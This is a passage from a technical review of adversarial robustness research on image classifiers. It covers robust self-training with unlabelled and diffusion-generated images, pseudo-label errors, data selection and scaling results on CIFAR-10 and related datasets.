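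Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, reached a similar result using principal component analysis instead of pseudo-labels. The two classes lie on opposite sides of zero, so the inputs vary most along the line between them. Principal component analysis finds that line from unlabelled inputs, and labels are needed only to decide which end belongs to which class. For neural networks, they proposed updating the pseudo-labels at every training step with the current model's predictions.

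In *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (2019), Najafi, Maeda and colleagues replaced the single pseudo-label with soft labels, which spread weight over several classes according to the adversarial loss. Carmon and colleagues noted that both groups tested their methods by removing labels from existing datasets and didn't add new images to CIFAR-10.

### Both accuracies on CIFAR-10

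The fairest baseline for the CIFAR-10 result is a network of the same size, trained with the same loss and stopped early. All robust accuracies below are for a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a PGD attack with 40 steps and five restarts. Carmon and colleagues tuned this attack against their own model.

| Training | Added images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, published WRN-34-10 | none | 84.9% | 55.4% |
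| TRADES, WRN-28-10, not stopped early | none | 85.8% | 50.8% |
| TRADES, WRN-28-10, stopped early | none | 84.5% | 54.1% |
| Robust self-training, WRN-28-10 | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |

The network trained with unlabelled images scored 5.2 points higher on clean accuracy and 8.4 points higher on robust accuracy than the early-stopped network of the same size. Its robust accuracy also didn't decline late in training, whereas it did without the extra images.

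A stronger attack reduces the gain but doesn't remove it. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) reported 58.6% accuracy under AutoAttack for a WRN-28-10 trained with the same 500,000 images. That is about 5.5 points above the 53.08% Croce and Hein measured for the published TRADES model, even though the TRADES network is larger.

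Carmon and colleagues also tested randomised smoothing, a defence whose robustness can be measured without an attack, so weak attacks can't explain any gain. The method classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common prediction. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, a theorem guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result. They trained the network with random noise instead of PGD attacks. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the unlabelled images raised guaranteed accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8% and clean accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%.

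### Replacing true labels on SVHN

Nobody had labelled the extra CIFAR-10 images by hand, so Carmon and colleagues couldn't use them to measure how much true labels would have added. They used SVHN instead, which has a core set of about 73,000 labelled digits and an extra set of about 531,000 easier ones, also labelled. They replaced the extra set's labels with pseudo-labels and compared the results with those from the true labels, using a WRN-16-8 and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

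| Training data | Ordinary training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core set | 96.6% | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| Core set and extra images with pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| Core set and extra images with true labels | 98.2% | 97.5% | 86.4% |

In adversarial training, adding images with pseudo-labels raised robust accuracy by 10.7 points, compared with 11.1 points for images with true labels. True labels mattered much more in ordinary training, where they raised clean accuracy by 1.6 points and pseudo-labels raised it by only 0.5.

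The table also shows how much adversarial training lowered clean accuracy. With the core set alone, the robust network was 1.9 points less accurate on clean images than the ordinary one. With the pseudo-labelled images, the two were equally accurate, and with true labels the difference was 0.7 points. A shortage of data therefore seems to have caused most of the loss of clean accuracy on SVHN at this budget.

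However, SVHN was a favourable test, because every extra image showed a digit and 98.4% of the pseudo-labels were correct. The perturbation budget was also half the 8/255 usually used for CIFAR-10, because adversarial training at 8/255 gave weak and inconsistent results on SVHN.

### Training with few labels

Uesato and colleagues developed nearly the same method independently and called it unsupervised adversarial training. It has three versions:

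- With fixed targets, an ordinary classifier assigns the pseudo-labels in advance, and the network trains on perturbed images with cross-entropy loss.
- With online targets, the network's current prediction for the unaltered image is the target for the perturbed one.
- UAT++ adds the two losses together.

UAT++ was the most robust of the three. Fixed targets did clearly better than online ones on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabelled images, but the two did about equally well on SVHN. Carmon and colleagues also found that fixed pseudo-labels worked better. They suggested that a robust network's own predictions are poorer targets because its clean accuracy never reaches that of an ordinary network.

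Uesato and colleagues then removed most of the labels from the training sets. The table gives robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, with perturbations of up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for SVHN.

| Dataset | Labelled images | Unlabelled images | Labelled images only | UAT++ | All images with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 32,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

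The paper states that UAT++ captured 97.6% and 97.9% of the improvement from true labels, but those figures appear to be ratios of the final accuracies (54.1/55.5 and 84.4/86.2). The shares of the improvement are about 94% and 91%, which is still strong. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 51.9% with 2,000 labels and 47.7% with 1,000.

Carmon and colleagues kept their 500,000 added images and removed labels from CIFAR-10. With 8,000 labels, the network was about as robust as the best one trained on all 50,000 labels without added images, and with 2,000 it was only 2 points less robust. Its clean accuracy in these runs was only slightly higher than that of the classifier that supplied the pseudo-labels. A shortage of labels therefore limits clean accuracy more than robust accuracy. The experiment somewhat understates the need for labels, because the network that selected the added images was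 trained on all 50,000.

### Wrong pseudo-labels

To test how much label errors matter, Uesato and colleagues trained the labelling classifier on between 500 and 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, which gave it error rates from 48% down to 7%. They then adversarially trained a network on 4,000 labelled and 16,000 pseudo-labelled images. Its robust accuracy barely changed as the error rate rose from 7% to 23%. Even with an error rate of 48%, its robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than that of the best network trained only on the labelled images.

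A classifier's labelling errors did more harm than random ones, probably because a classifier tends to confuse the same classes repeatedly and the network learns the confusion. With random errors at a similar rate, the advantage was 8.0 points. A classifier's errors harmed ordinary training much more, lowering clean accuracy by 0.78 points for each additional point of label error.

### Images from other classes

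An image that belongs to none of the classes has no correct label. In the Gaussian task, Carmon and colleagues modelled such inputs as pure noise. If only a share α of the unlabelled inputs is relevant, self-training needs 1/α² times as many unlabelled inputs as it would if all of them were relevant. At α = 0.5, it needs four times as many unlabelled inputs, including twice as many relevant ones.

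They also mixed random Tiny Images into their selected set, keeping the total at 500,000, and trained WRN-40-2 networks on the mixtures. With about 80% selected images, the results were close to those with the full selection, and with 50%, robustness still improved noticeably. Random images alone barely raised robust accuracy under PGD, and they reduced the guaranteed accuracy of networks trained for randomised smoothing.

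Uesato and colleagues had more trouble with irrelevant images. They selected images from Tiny Images by keyword, then ranked them by the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. They tested the resulting networks with the usual 20-step attack and with MultiTargeted, a much stronger attack that tries each wrong class separately. The last network in the table has 106 layers, and the others have 34.

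| Training | Added images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20 steps | Robust accuracy, MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | none | 84.92% | 57.11% | 52.58% |
| UAT++ | 100,000 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| UAT++ | 200,000 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| UAT++ | 500,000 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| UAT++, 106 layers | 200,000 | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

Going from 200,000 to 500,000 added images lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points and robust accuracy by about 4. Uesato and colleagues blamed images from other classes, since their classifier had no "none of these" option. The keywords also yielded only about 50,000 images of deer or frogs, compared with a million of dogs. Some classes had too few suitable images, so the researchers filled the gaps with duplicates. Carmon and colleagues selected images more carefully, which may explain why adding 500,000 helped in their experiment,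 but the two groups also used different losses, batch sizes and networks.

The last column also shows that the measured gain depends on the attack. At the same depth, adding 200,000 images raised accuracy by 5.07 points under the 20-step attack but by only 0.77 under MultiTargeted. The 106-layer network gained 3.72 points over TRADES under MultiTargeted, though part of that gain comes from its size. Uesato and colleagues had noticed that the smaller networks could not fit the enlarged training set.

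### Near-duplicates of test images

CIFAR-10's test images also come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so extra training images from that collection may include near-duplicates of the test images. In the first version of their paper, Uesato and colleagues removed only exact duplicates. When they also removed near-duplicates, robust accuracy fell by about 0.5 to 2 points across their experiments.

They removed about one million images after comparing summaries of their overall layout. Carmon and colleagues compared pixel values and removed about 13.5 million, so leakage is unlikely to explain their gain. An error of up to 2 points would still have exceeded the 0.77-point gain under MultiTargeted, so duplicate removal matters when the reported improvement is small.

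### How much of each batch to give to the added images

The share of unlabelled images in each batch also affects robust accuracy. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared several ratios on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and found that 3 labelled images to 7 unlabelled ones worked best. This ratio gave 1.32 points more robust accuracy than an equal split with one million unlabelled images, and 0.95 points more with Carmon and colleagues' 500,000.

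At the best ratio, a batch of 256 has about 77 labelled and 179 unlabelled images. If the unlabelled set has 500,000 images, each labelled CIFAR-10 image still comes up about four times as often as each unlabelled one. The right balance presumably depends on how relevant the added images are. Carmon and colleagues drew SVHN batches from a single pool, weighting every image equally, because all the extra images were digits.

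### Selecting a smaller set

Half a million extra images need storage and lengthen training, and the network may learn little from many of them. In work released in 2025 and accepted for a 2026 conference, Ghosh and colleagues tried to keep only the most useful images by looking for those near the decision boundary, where a small perturbation is most likely to change the predicted class.

Their best method uses the ordinary classifier that supplies the pseudo-labels. For every unlabelled image, it takes the output of the network's second-to-last layer, a list of numbers that describes the image's features. The k-means algorithm then divides these lists into k clusters, each with a centre, so that the lists lie as close as possible to their own centres. If d₁ and d₂ are an image's distances to the nearest and second-nearest centres, the selection score is

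Δd = |d₁ − d₂|

An image with distances of 4.0 and 4.1 has a score of 0.1 and probably lies between two classes, while one with distances of 2 and 6 has a score of 4 and lies well inside a cluster. The method selects the images with the lowest scores, then adds random ones so that the network doesn't overfit to the boundary. The best share of boundary images was 60% in a test that kept 10% of the extra SVHN images, and 40% in a test with 20% of a set of generated CIFAR-10 images.

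Carmon and colleagues chose the images that their network classified most confidently, to exclude irrelevant ones. Clustering then does the opposite and picks the most ambiguous images from that set.

The CIFAR-10 results below are for a WRN-28-10 and a budget of 0.031, which is about 8/255.

| Added images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
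| None | 84.9% | 55.4% | 49.2% | 10.7 hours |
| 50,000 at random | 85.2% | 56.0% | 52.4% | 14.3 hours |
| 50,000 by clustering | 87.2% | 58.2% | 55.3% | 14.8 hours |
| 100,000 at random | 87.1% | 57.5% | 54.2% | 14.3 hours |
| 100,000 by clustering | 88.7% | 60.7% | 57.8% | 14.8 hours |
| All 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% | 58.6% | 28.5 hours |

Training on a fifth of the images, chosen by clustering, came within 1 point of the full set in clean accuracy and within 0.8 points under AutoAttack, in about half the training time. A random fifth was 4.4 points behind the full set under AutoAttack. The baseline without added images looks too weak, because it scored almost 4 points lower under AutoAttack than the published TRADES model despite matching its clean and PGD accuracies. This doesn't affect the comparison between clustering and random selection.

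On SVHN, training with a tenth of the extra images gave almost the same robust accuracy under AutoAttack as training with all of them (75.2% compared with 75.3%), but clean accuracy was 1 point lower, at 96.1%. In a test on chest X-rays, robust accuracy was 58% with all the unlabelled images, 56% with a tenth chosen by clustering, and 53% with a tenth chosen at random. The test set had only about 170 X-rays, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

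The saving in training time on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from stopping sooner. Ghosh and colleagues also trained on all 500,000 images for only 100 epochs, which took the same amount of computation as training on the selected fifth. With a stepwise learning rate schedule, this gave 88.0% clean accuracy, 60.6% under PGD and 57.6% under AutoAttack, almost the same as with clustering. On images made by a generative model, however, the selected fifth was still 1.7 points more accurate under PGD at equal training time. For the Tiny Images, clustering mainly helps by cutting the storage needed for training to a fifth, although the full set still has to be collected and labelled first.

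## Adding images made by generative models

A generative model learns from a set of images and produces new ones that resemble them, so it can supply extra training data without anyone collecting more. Adding these images to adversarial training can raise both clean and robust accuracy by several percentage points, even when the model learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. This is puzzling because the generated images then contain no new observations. Everything in them comes from the 50,000 originals, random numbers and the design of the generative model.

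Generated images can help partly because the generator's design contains assumptions about the data that the classifier lacks. In the worked Gaussian case, one labelled example was enough to train a robust classifier if the learner was given the fact that all coordinates of the class mean are equal. A generator with that fact built in can pass it on, through the data it generates, to a learner that lacks it. Fitting the generator to the single example means averaging its 10,000 coordinates, which estimates the common value in the mean to within about 0.05. The generator can then produce any number of labelled inputs with almost the right mean, and the learner reaches almost perfect robust accuracy by averaging them.

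### From the training set to a mixed batch

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, described a method with three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and a generative model on the original training set.
2. Draw images from the generative model and label them with the ordinary classifier.
3. Adversarially train a new classifier on the original and generated images together.

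The last step minimises

α · E_original { max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) } + (1 − α) · E_generated { max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, c(x)) }

Here c(x) is the ordinary classifier's label for a generated image, and α is the share of original images in each batch. When α = 1, the method is plain adversarial training. Otherwise, it is robust self-training with generated images in place of collected ones.

The best generator tested was DDPM, an early diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that has been added to training images in many steps. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step.

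The DDPM that Gowal and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 generates images without class labels, so they labelled the images with a WRN-28-10 that was 95.68% accurate on the test set. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a class-conditional model, which takes the desired class as input, so that class serves as the label. For a set of one million images, they generated five million, scored each one with an ordinary classifier and kept the top 20% of each class. For larger sets, they kept every generated image.

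Each batch then mixes original and generated images in a fixed proportion. Wang and colleagues used 30% original images when they had a million generated ones, and 20% when they had more. They counted 50,000 images as one epoch however many they had generated, so at 30% an epoch has 15,000 original images and 35,000 generated ones. Over 400 epochs, each original image is used 120 times and each generated one about 14 times. An epoch takes no longer than it would without generated images, but training and running the generator takes extra time.

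### Conditions for generated images to help

Gowal and colleagues stated four conditions on the labels and the generator:

- Accurate labels: the ordinary classifier is right about every realistic image.
- Matching distribution: the generator produces each kind of realistic image as often as it occurs in reality.
- No accidental adversarial examples: the generator never produces an input that lies within the attack budget of a realistic image but that the ordinary classifier assigns to another class.
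- Coverage: the generator has some chance of producing images in every region of the realistic set.

They proved that training on generated images works as well as training on the true distribution if the labels are accurate and the generated distribution matches the true one, because the two training problems are then identical. For a classifier with unlimited capacity, they replaced the requirement of a matching distribution with the last two conditions. Such a classifier can fit rare images without doing worse on common ones, so the generator doesn't have to produce images in the right proportions.

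The condition on accidental adversarial examples is too weak for that second result. Suppose a realistic image lies at 0 on a line, and the generator often produces an unrealistic input at 1.5ε with a different label. They are more than ε apart, so the condition holds, but an attacker can move either one to 0.8ε. No classifier can be right in both cases, and if the generated input is more common in training, the classifier will learn that input's label at 0.8ε and misclassify the perturbed realistic image. Requiring inputs with different labels to be more than 2ε apart would prevent this conflict.

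The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, and generated images help even when many of the labels are wrong. When Gowal and colleagues labelled a million DDPM images with a classifier that was 74.47% accurate, a WRN-28-10 reached 58.15% robust accuracy, compared with 54.44% without generated images. It reached 60.73% with the better labels.

Even a poor generator can improve robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-10 images to 200 principal components, fitted a normal distribution to each class, and drew a million samples, which look like coloured blurs. Adding them to training in batches with 80% original images raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, and every share of originals from 50% to 90% gave some gain. The effect is small, given that ten networks trained without generated images had a spread of 0.39 points and that 80% was the best of several shares tested.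 But it fits the theory, in which coverage matters more than realism when the classifier is large.

A more direct test of capacity used images from another generator, BigGAN, as the real data. The training set was 99% blurs and 1% BigGAN images from all ten classes. On new BigGAN images, a WRN-70-16 had 17.37 points higher robust accuracy than a ResNet-18, so the larger network made much better use of the few realistic examples.

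### Which generators help most

Gowal and colleagues compared the blurs with images from four generative models trained only on CIFAR-10: VDVAE, BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and DDPM. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild them. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones.

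The Fréchet Inception distance (FID) is a common measure of a generator's quality. An image-recognition network called Inception converts real and generated images into lists of features, and the FID compares the means and covariances of the two sets of features. A lower FID means the two sets are closer. But a generator that only copied its training images would have an almost perfect FID while providing no new images to train on.

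Gowal and colleagues therefore also checked which images the generated ones resembled. They pooled 10,000 images each from the training set, the test set and the generator, and used Inception features to find each generated image's nearest neighbour in the pool. With an ideal generator, a third of these neighbours would come from each group. The robust accuracies below are for a WRN-28-10 trained with the best-performing share of original images, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

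| Generator | FID | Neighbour in training set | Neighbour in test set | Neighbour among generated images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 54.44% |
| Normal distribution per class | 117.62 | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 58.17% |
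| DDPM | 3.15 | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 60.73% |

The neighbours of DDPM's images are closest to the ideal, and those images helped most even though StyleGAN2 has a better FID. Gowal and colleagues suggested that StyleGAN2 slightly memorises its training images, but the evidence is a difference of 91 neighbours in 10,000, which could be due to chance. Mixup blends existing images, and 90.34% of the neighbours of its images were in the training set, which may explain why it adds so little to adversarial training.

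Because BigGAN's images lack variety, robustness learned from them carries over poorly to real images. A network trained only on BigGAN images had about 95% robust accuracy on new BigGAN images but only 43.34% on the CIFAR-10 test set. A network trained only on DDPM images reached 58.43% on the test set, higher than the 54.44% from training on the real images alone.

The generators rank differently on clean accuracy. The largest gain across mixing shares was 3.45 points with StyleGAN2, 2.05 with DDPM and 1.27 with BigGAN, while VDVAE gave none. Choosing a generator by robust accuracy alone can therefore mean a smaller gain in clean accuracy.

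A WRN-70-16 trained for 2,000 epochs with 100 million DDPM images reached 88.74% clean and 66.10% robust accuracy. The best earlier networks of that size reached 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy without extra data, and 91.10% and 65.87% with images from 80 Million Tiny Images. The generated images matched the collected photographs in robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was more than 2 points lower.

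### When robustness carries over to real images

A classifier that is robust on generated images is useful only if it is also robust on real ones. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) proved a limit on how much less robust it can be on real images. They measured robustness as the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. Between two distributions with the same class proportions, this average differs by at most their conditional Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that images must be moved, within each class, to turn one distribution into the other.

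The proof pairs each real image with a generated image of the same class, choosing the pairing that minimizes the average distance between them. Suppose a generated image is 0.10 away from the nearest misclassified input and 0.03 away from its real partner. By the triangle inequality, the real image is at least 0.07 away from any misclassified input. Averaging over all pairs gives the theorem.

The bound concerns an average distance, not robust accuracy, and the average can be high even if many images have no robustness. The bound is also uninformative unless the two distributions are very close. If turning one into the other requires moving the average pixel value by more than the attack budget, a classifier that is robust on generated images can fail on most real ones without violating the bound.

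Computing the conditional Wasserstein distance from samples is hard, so Sehwag and colleagues used a substitute called ARC. They adversarially trained a classifier to distinguish generated from real images at a series of attack budgets. Without an attack, even a four-layer network was nearly 100% accurate for every generator, so an ordinary classifier can't be used to rank the generators. As the budget grows, accuracy falls towards 50%, and it falls sooner when the generated and real images are closer together. ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line.

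A simple case shows how ARC relates to distance. If all real images are identical, and all generated images are identical and a distance r away, an attacker can make them indistinguishable by moving each one r/2 towards the other. Accuracy is 100% up to a budget of r/2 and 50% after that, so ARC is ½ × r/2 = r/4. Sehwag and colleagues proved that the conditional Wasserstein distance is at least four times ARC.

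That inequality is the less useful one because a guarantee of robustness needs an upper limit on the distance, and ARC gives only a lower limit. ARC also ignores labels, so a generator that confused cats with dogs could still have a low ARC. The support for ARC is experimental. Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a million images from each of seven generators, with no original images, and tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

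| Generator | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy on real test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

ARC ranked all seven generators correctly, while FID ranked StyleGAN above DDPM and the worst generator fourth. Seven generators are a small sample, but the DDPM result agrees with that of Gowal and colleagues. The ResNet-18 trained on the 50,000 original images had 48.7% robust accuracy, so here too, training on DDPM images alone gave higher robust accuracy than training on the images DDPM had learned from.

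Sehwag and colleagues then added one generated image to each batch for every original image, which doubled the training time. DDPM images raised a WRN-34-10's clean accuracy from 84.9% to 87.0% and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.1% to 60.6%. StyleGAN images raised its clean accuracy to 86.0% but lowered its robust accuracy to 52.5%. Using the robust discriminator to pick the most realistic images raised robust accuracy by another half a percentage point on average.

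They also tested randomised smoothing, which gives a statistical guarantee of robust accuracy. At a perturbation budget equivalent to 2/255, ten million generated images raised guaranteed accuracy from 58.6% to 66.2%, compared with 63.8% for the half million photographs used by Carmon and colleagues.

### Why robust training benefits more than ordinary training

Generated images with pseudo-labels help ordinary training much less than adversarial training. Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, explained the difference by splitting a robust model's error into two main parts. One comes from mistakes in the model that supplies the pseudo-labels, and the other comes from differences between generated and real inputs.

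In ordinary linear regression, errors in the pseudo-labels cancel the benefit of the extra inputs. The pseudo-labels come from weights θ̂ fitted to the original data, so a new model trained on unlimited inputs with those labels recovers θ̂, including its errors.

Robust regression differs because its best weights depend on how the inputs vary as well as on how the labels depend on the inputs. For normally distributed inputs with independent coordinates, the best robust weight is the true weight multiplied by s/(s + λ), where s is the variance of that coordinate and λ is zero without an attack and positive with one. If λ is 1, a coordinate with variance 4 keeps 80% of its weight and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20%. Finding these weights requires the variances, which can be estimated from unlabeled inputs.

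The same shrinkage makes errors in the pseudo-labels matter less. If θ̂ is 0.1 too high in both coordinates and λ stays at 1, the robust weights are too high by only 0.08 and 0.02. In simulations, Xing and colleagues found that the extra error from pseudo-labels became smaller relative to the error of plain adversarial training as the attack grew stronger.

According to the same theory, the error that an ideal generator introduces disappears as the number of generated images grows. A poor generator's error remains, but adding a modest number of its images, or giving them a low weight, can still help by reducing random error. This agrees with the experiment on blurs, where the blurs helped only when at least half of each batch was original images.

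The main theorem doesn't fully resolve the original puzzle, because it covers linear models and assumes that the generator is independent of the training set. Xing and colleagues separately considered generators trained on the same data, and argued that such generators can help when they build in knowledge about the inputs, such as the form of their distribution, that adversarial training can't use directly. This is a plausible explanation of why diffusion models help, but nobody has identified exactly which of their assumptions are useful to a robust classifier.

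### A better diffusion model

If the closeness of generated images to the real distribution matters, a better generator should give a better classifier. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model that needs only about 20 sampling steps. EDM's FID on CIFAR-10 is 1.97 without class information, compared with 3.17 for DDPM, although people can't tell the two models' images apart.

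In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a WRN-28-10 trained for 800 epochs with a million DDPM-generated images reached 87.33% clean accuracy and 60.73% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. With a million EDM images instead, the same number of epochs and almost the same training recipe, the same network reached 91.43% clean and 63.96% robust accuracy.

Part of this gain comes from the labels. In 400-epoch runs, class-conditional EDM images gave 91.12% clean and 63.35% robust accuracy, while unconditional images labelled by a classifier gave 89.76% and 62.45%. Class conditioning therefore added 1.4 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points of robust accuracy, partly because the labels were more reliable and partly because the images were slightly more realistic.

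Wang and colleagues varied the number of sampling steps to isolate the effect of image quality. Five steps gave an FID of 35.54, and the classifier reached 88.92% clean and 57.78% robust accuracy. Ten steps lowered the FID to 2.48 and raised the accuracies to 90.96% and 62.81%. Twenty steps gave the best FID, 1.82, and the best accuracies. Five repeated runs varied by only about 0.1 points, so the half-point gain in robust accuracy from ten to twenty steps is probably real.

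FID therefore predicts robust accuracy well when only the generator's sampling changes. It fails in comparisons between diffusion models and GANs, whose images can match real ones in mean and covariance but differ in other ways that affect robustness.

### The end of robust overfitting

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of generated images while keeping training at 400 epochs. They used a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255.

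| Generated images | Clean accuracy, end | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.59% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 85.47% | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 87.47% | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 89.48% | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 90.58% | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 90.89% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 90.93% | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 20 million | 91.07% | 64.27% | 64.16% |
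| 50 million | 91.15% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, robust accuracy peaked at epoch 91 and then fell by 9 points. By the end of training, it was nearly 60 points higher on the training images than on the test images. The decline after the peak shrank as the number of generated images grew, and disappeared at 500,000. More generated images also lowered accuracy on the training images and raised it on the test images, as one would expect if the network had less opportunity to memorise.

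In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) still call this recipe arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting, and they reuse its sets of 1, 20 and 50 million images. According to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), all the top models on RobustBench use generated data.

The gains in the table are small beyond a million images. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the network's limited capacity. Training length is also a limit, because 400 epochs draw only about 14 to 16 million generated images. A run with 50 million available images never uses most of them, and going from 20 to 50 million could hardly have made a difference.

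### More images, longer training and a larger network

The headline results from Wang and colleagues change several things at once. All of these runs are on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | Generated images | Batch size | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 512 | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 1,024 | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
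| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,048 | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 2,048 | 1,600 | 92.27% | 67.17% |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 512 | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| WRN-70-16 | 5 million | 512 | 800 | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 1,024 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The run with 20 million images had 4 points more robust accuracy than the first run with one million, but it also trained for six times as many epochs. With one million images, doubling the epochs from 400 to 800 raised robust accuracy by 0.61 points and clean accuracy by 0.31, though the second run's larger batch may explain some of that. If every further doubling helped as much, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs with one million images would add about 1.6 points of robust accuracy, well short of 4. This is an extrapolation, since nobody reported that run.

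More images alone don't explain the 4 points either, since at 400 epochs even 50 million images added only 1.2 points. The gain depends on both more images and longer training. With 20 million images, going from 400 to 800 epochs raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 63.84% to 65.63%, about three times the gain with one million images. At 2,400 epochs it was 67.30%. Without any generated images, robust accuracy peaked lower in the longer run than in the shorter one. A large set of images helps mainly by letting the network keep learning for longer.

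The highest figure, 70.69%, is due partly to a larger network. The WRN-70-16 has 267 million weights, about seven times as many as the WRN-28-10. When both were trained with the same million images, batch size and number of epochs, the larger network's robust accuracy was 2.2 points higher and its clean accuracy 0.9 points higher.

Adding generated images recovered much of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. In these experiments, a WRN-28-10 with ordinary training scored 96.15% on clean images. With adversarial training, it reached 84.55% at best without generated images and 92.44% with 20 million, which closes about two thirds of the gap. The remaining 3.7 points could be due to the task, the network's capacity or the generator's imperfections.

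The balance between clean and robust accuracy also changed, and giving up more clean accuracy now adds very little robustness. With a million generated images, lowering the TRADES weight β from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 91.12% to 92.46% and lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.32%. Raising β to 8 lowered both. In Zhang and colleagues' original experiments, raising β from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 6 points and reduced clean accuracy by 5, though they used a different network and attack, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

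### Other datasets and the value of outside images

On CIFAR-100, the best WRN-70-16 without generated images had 60.86% clean and 30.03% robust accuracy. With 50 million EDM images and ten times as many epochs, Wang and colleagues reached 75.22% and 42.67%. Clean accuracy rose by 14.4 points and robust accuracy by 12.6. On CIFAR-10, the gains for the same type of network were 8.0 and 13.6 points.

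Generated images don't always raise clean accuracy. When Gowal and colleagues added a million DDPM images to CIFAR-100 training, the same type of network gained 3.5 points of robust accuracy and lost 0.4 points of clean accuracy. The images' labels came from a classifier that was wrong on 20% of test images, which may be why clean accuracy fell. Clean accuracy was 70.21% with a million class-conditional EDM images.

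On SVHN, 50 million generated images raised a WRN-28-10 from 92.87% to 95.56% in clean accuracy and from 56.83% to 64.01% in robust accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much less generated images help when the generator is trained only on the original dataset. They used TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 100,000 training images in 200 classes. They generated a million images with an EDM trained on TinyImageNet alone, and another million with an EDM trained on all of ImageNet. The classifier was a WRN-28-10, and the perturbation budget was 8/255.

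| Generator's training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No generated images | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| TinyImageNet | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| ImageNet | 65.19% | 31.30% |

Images from the generator trained without outside images raised clean and robust accuracy by about 2 points each. Images from the generator trained on ImageNet raised clean accuracy by almost 14 points and robust accuracy by 10. The comparison isn't exact, because the two runs mixed original and generated images in different proportions, and the ImageNet generator may have been trained on some of the test images. But the difference is so large that the outside images probably account for most of it.

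## What happens as the extra data are scaled up

The best CIFAR-10 result of Wang, Pang and colleagues combined more images, longer training and a larger network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues varied network size, number of images and image quality separately in more than 230 training runs. They used the results to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and training data.

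### Network size, number of images and FID

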